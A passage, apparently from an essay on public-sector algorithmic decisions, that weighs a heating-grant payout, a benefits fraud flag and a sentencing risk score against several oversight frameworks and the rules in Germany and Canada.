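| Canada | The department | Yes | Depends on the level | Courts not covered |

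The only disagreement about the heating grant is how much paperwork it needs. Green would want a published report and a vote if the stakes were high enough, while Coglianese and Lai expect little controversy over small sums. Suppose the software pays 10,000 households and 200 of them don't qualify, which costs the city €60,000. Having officers check every file for 20 minutes at €30 an hour would cost €100,000, so even if the officers made no mistakes, the city would do better to let honest people keep the money. If it demanded repayment, a generous scheme would start to look like Robodebt. The city should also write to households with no tax record, because the software can't identify them.

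The tests give much more conflicting results for the fraud flag. Suppose 200 of 20,000 claims are fraudulent. The software flags 516 claims, 120 of them correctly. Officers working from tips used to stop the same number, 60 of them correctly. The software catches twice as many cheats and stops payments to fewer honest people, 396 instead of 456, so it easily passes the test of comparison with existing decisions.

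But 396 people who have done nothing wrong lose their income, and comparing the two systems doesn't show that this is avoidable, because the old system did the same thing. The agency could keep paying while it investigates. If an investigation takes four weeks and the benefit is €200 a week, the agency would pay the 120 cheats €96,000, some of which it might recover. Stopping payment at once withholds €316,800 from honest claimants. The prediction is the same either way, so stopping payment needs a justification beyond accuracy.

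Current rules handle this case unevenly. In Germany, suspected fraud would presumably be a reason for an official to handle the case, but a quick signature from that official might be enough. In Canada, the system could be classed as Level II because the agency can restart a payment, and software could then stop the payment without a person's involvement. But a family evicted in the third week does not get its flat back when the payments resume. Crick's questions are more useful here because an inspector could use them to check whether the official had the bank statement that explained the flag and whether the claimant knew what to dispute. Wang and colleagues' definition excludes this case because fraud in a current claim is not a future event, yet they use the Dutch benefits scandal to illustrate their objection about contesting decisions.

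The sentencing score fails most of the tests, and it partly fails even the most lenient, Coglianese and Lai's, which requires a precise goal. Reducing reoffending can be precise enough, but a just sentence cannot, so the score could inform only one of the things a judge has to weigh. Coglianese and Lai note that the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* accepted a score that did not determine the sentence. Green replies that the court's reasoning is circular. If the score changes no sentences, there is no point in using it, and if it changes some, it has helped to decide them.

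A court could avoid this circularity by using the score only to decide who gets one of a limited number of places in a treatment programme. The judge would first set the length of the sentence according to the offence, without seeing the score. The court could then measure the outcome of the treatment decision by assigning some places by the score and others by the judge's own choice, and comparing each group's reoffending with that of similar offenders who got no place.
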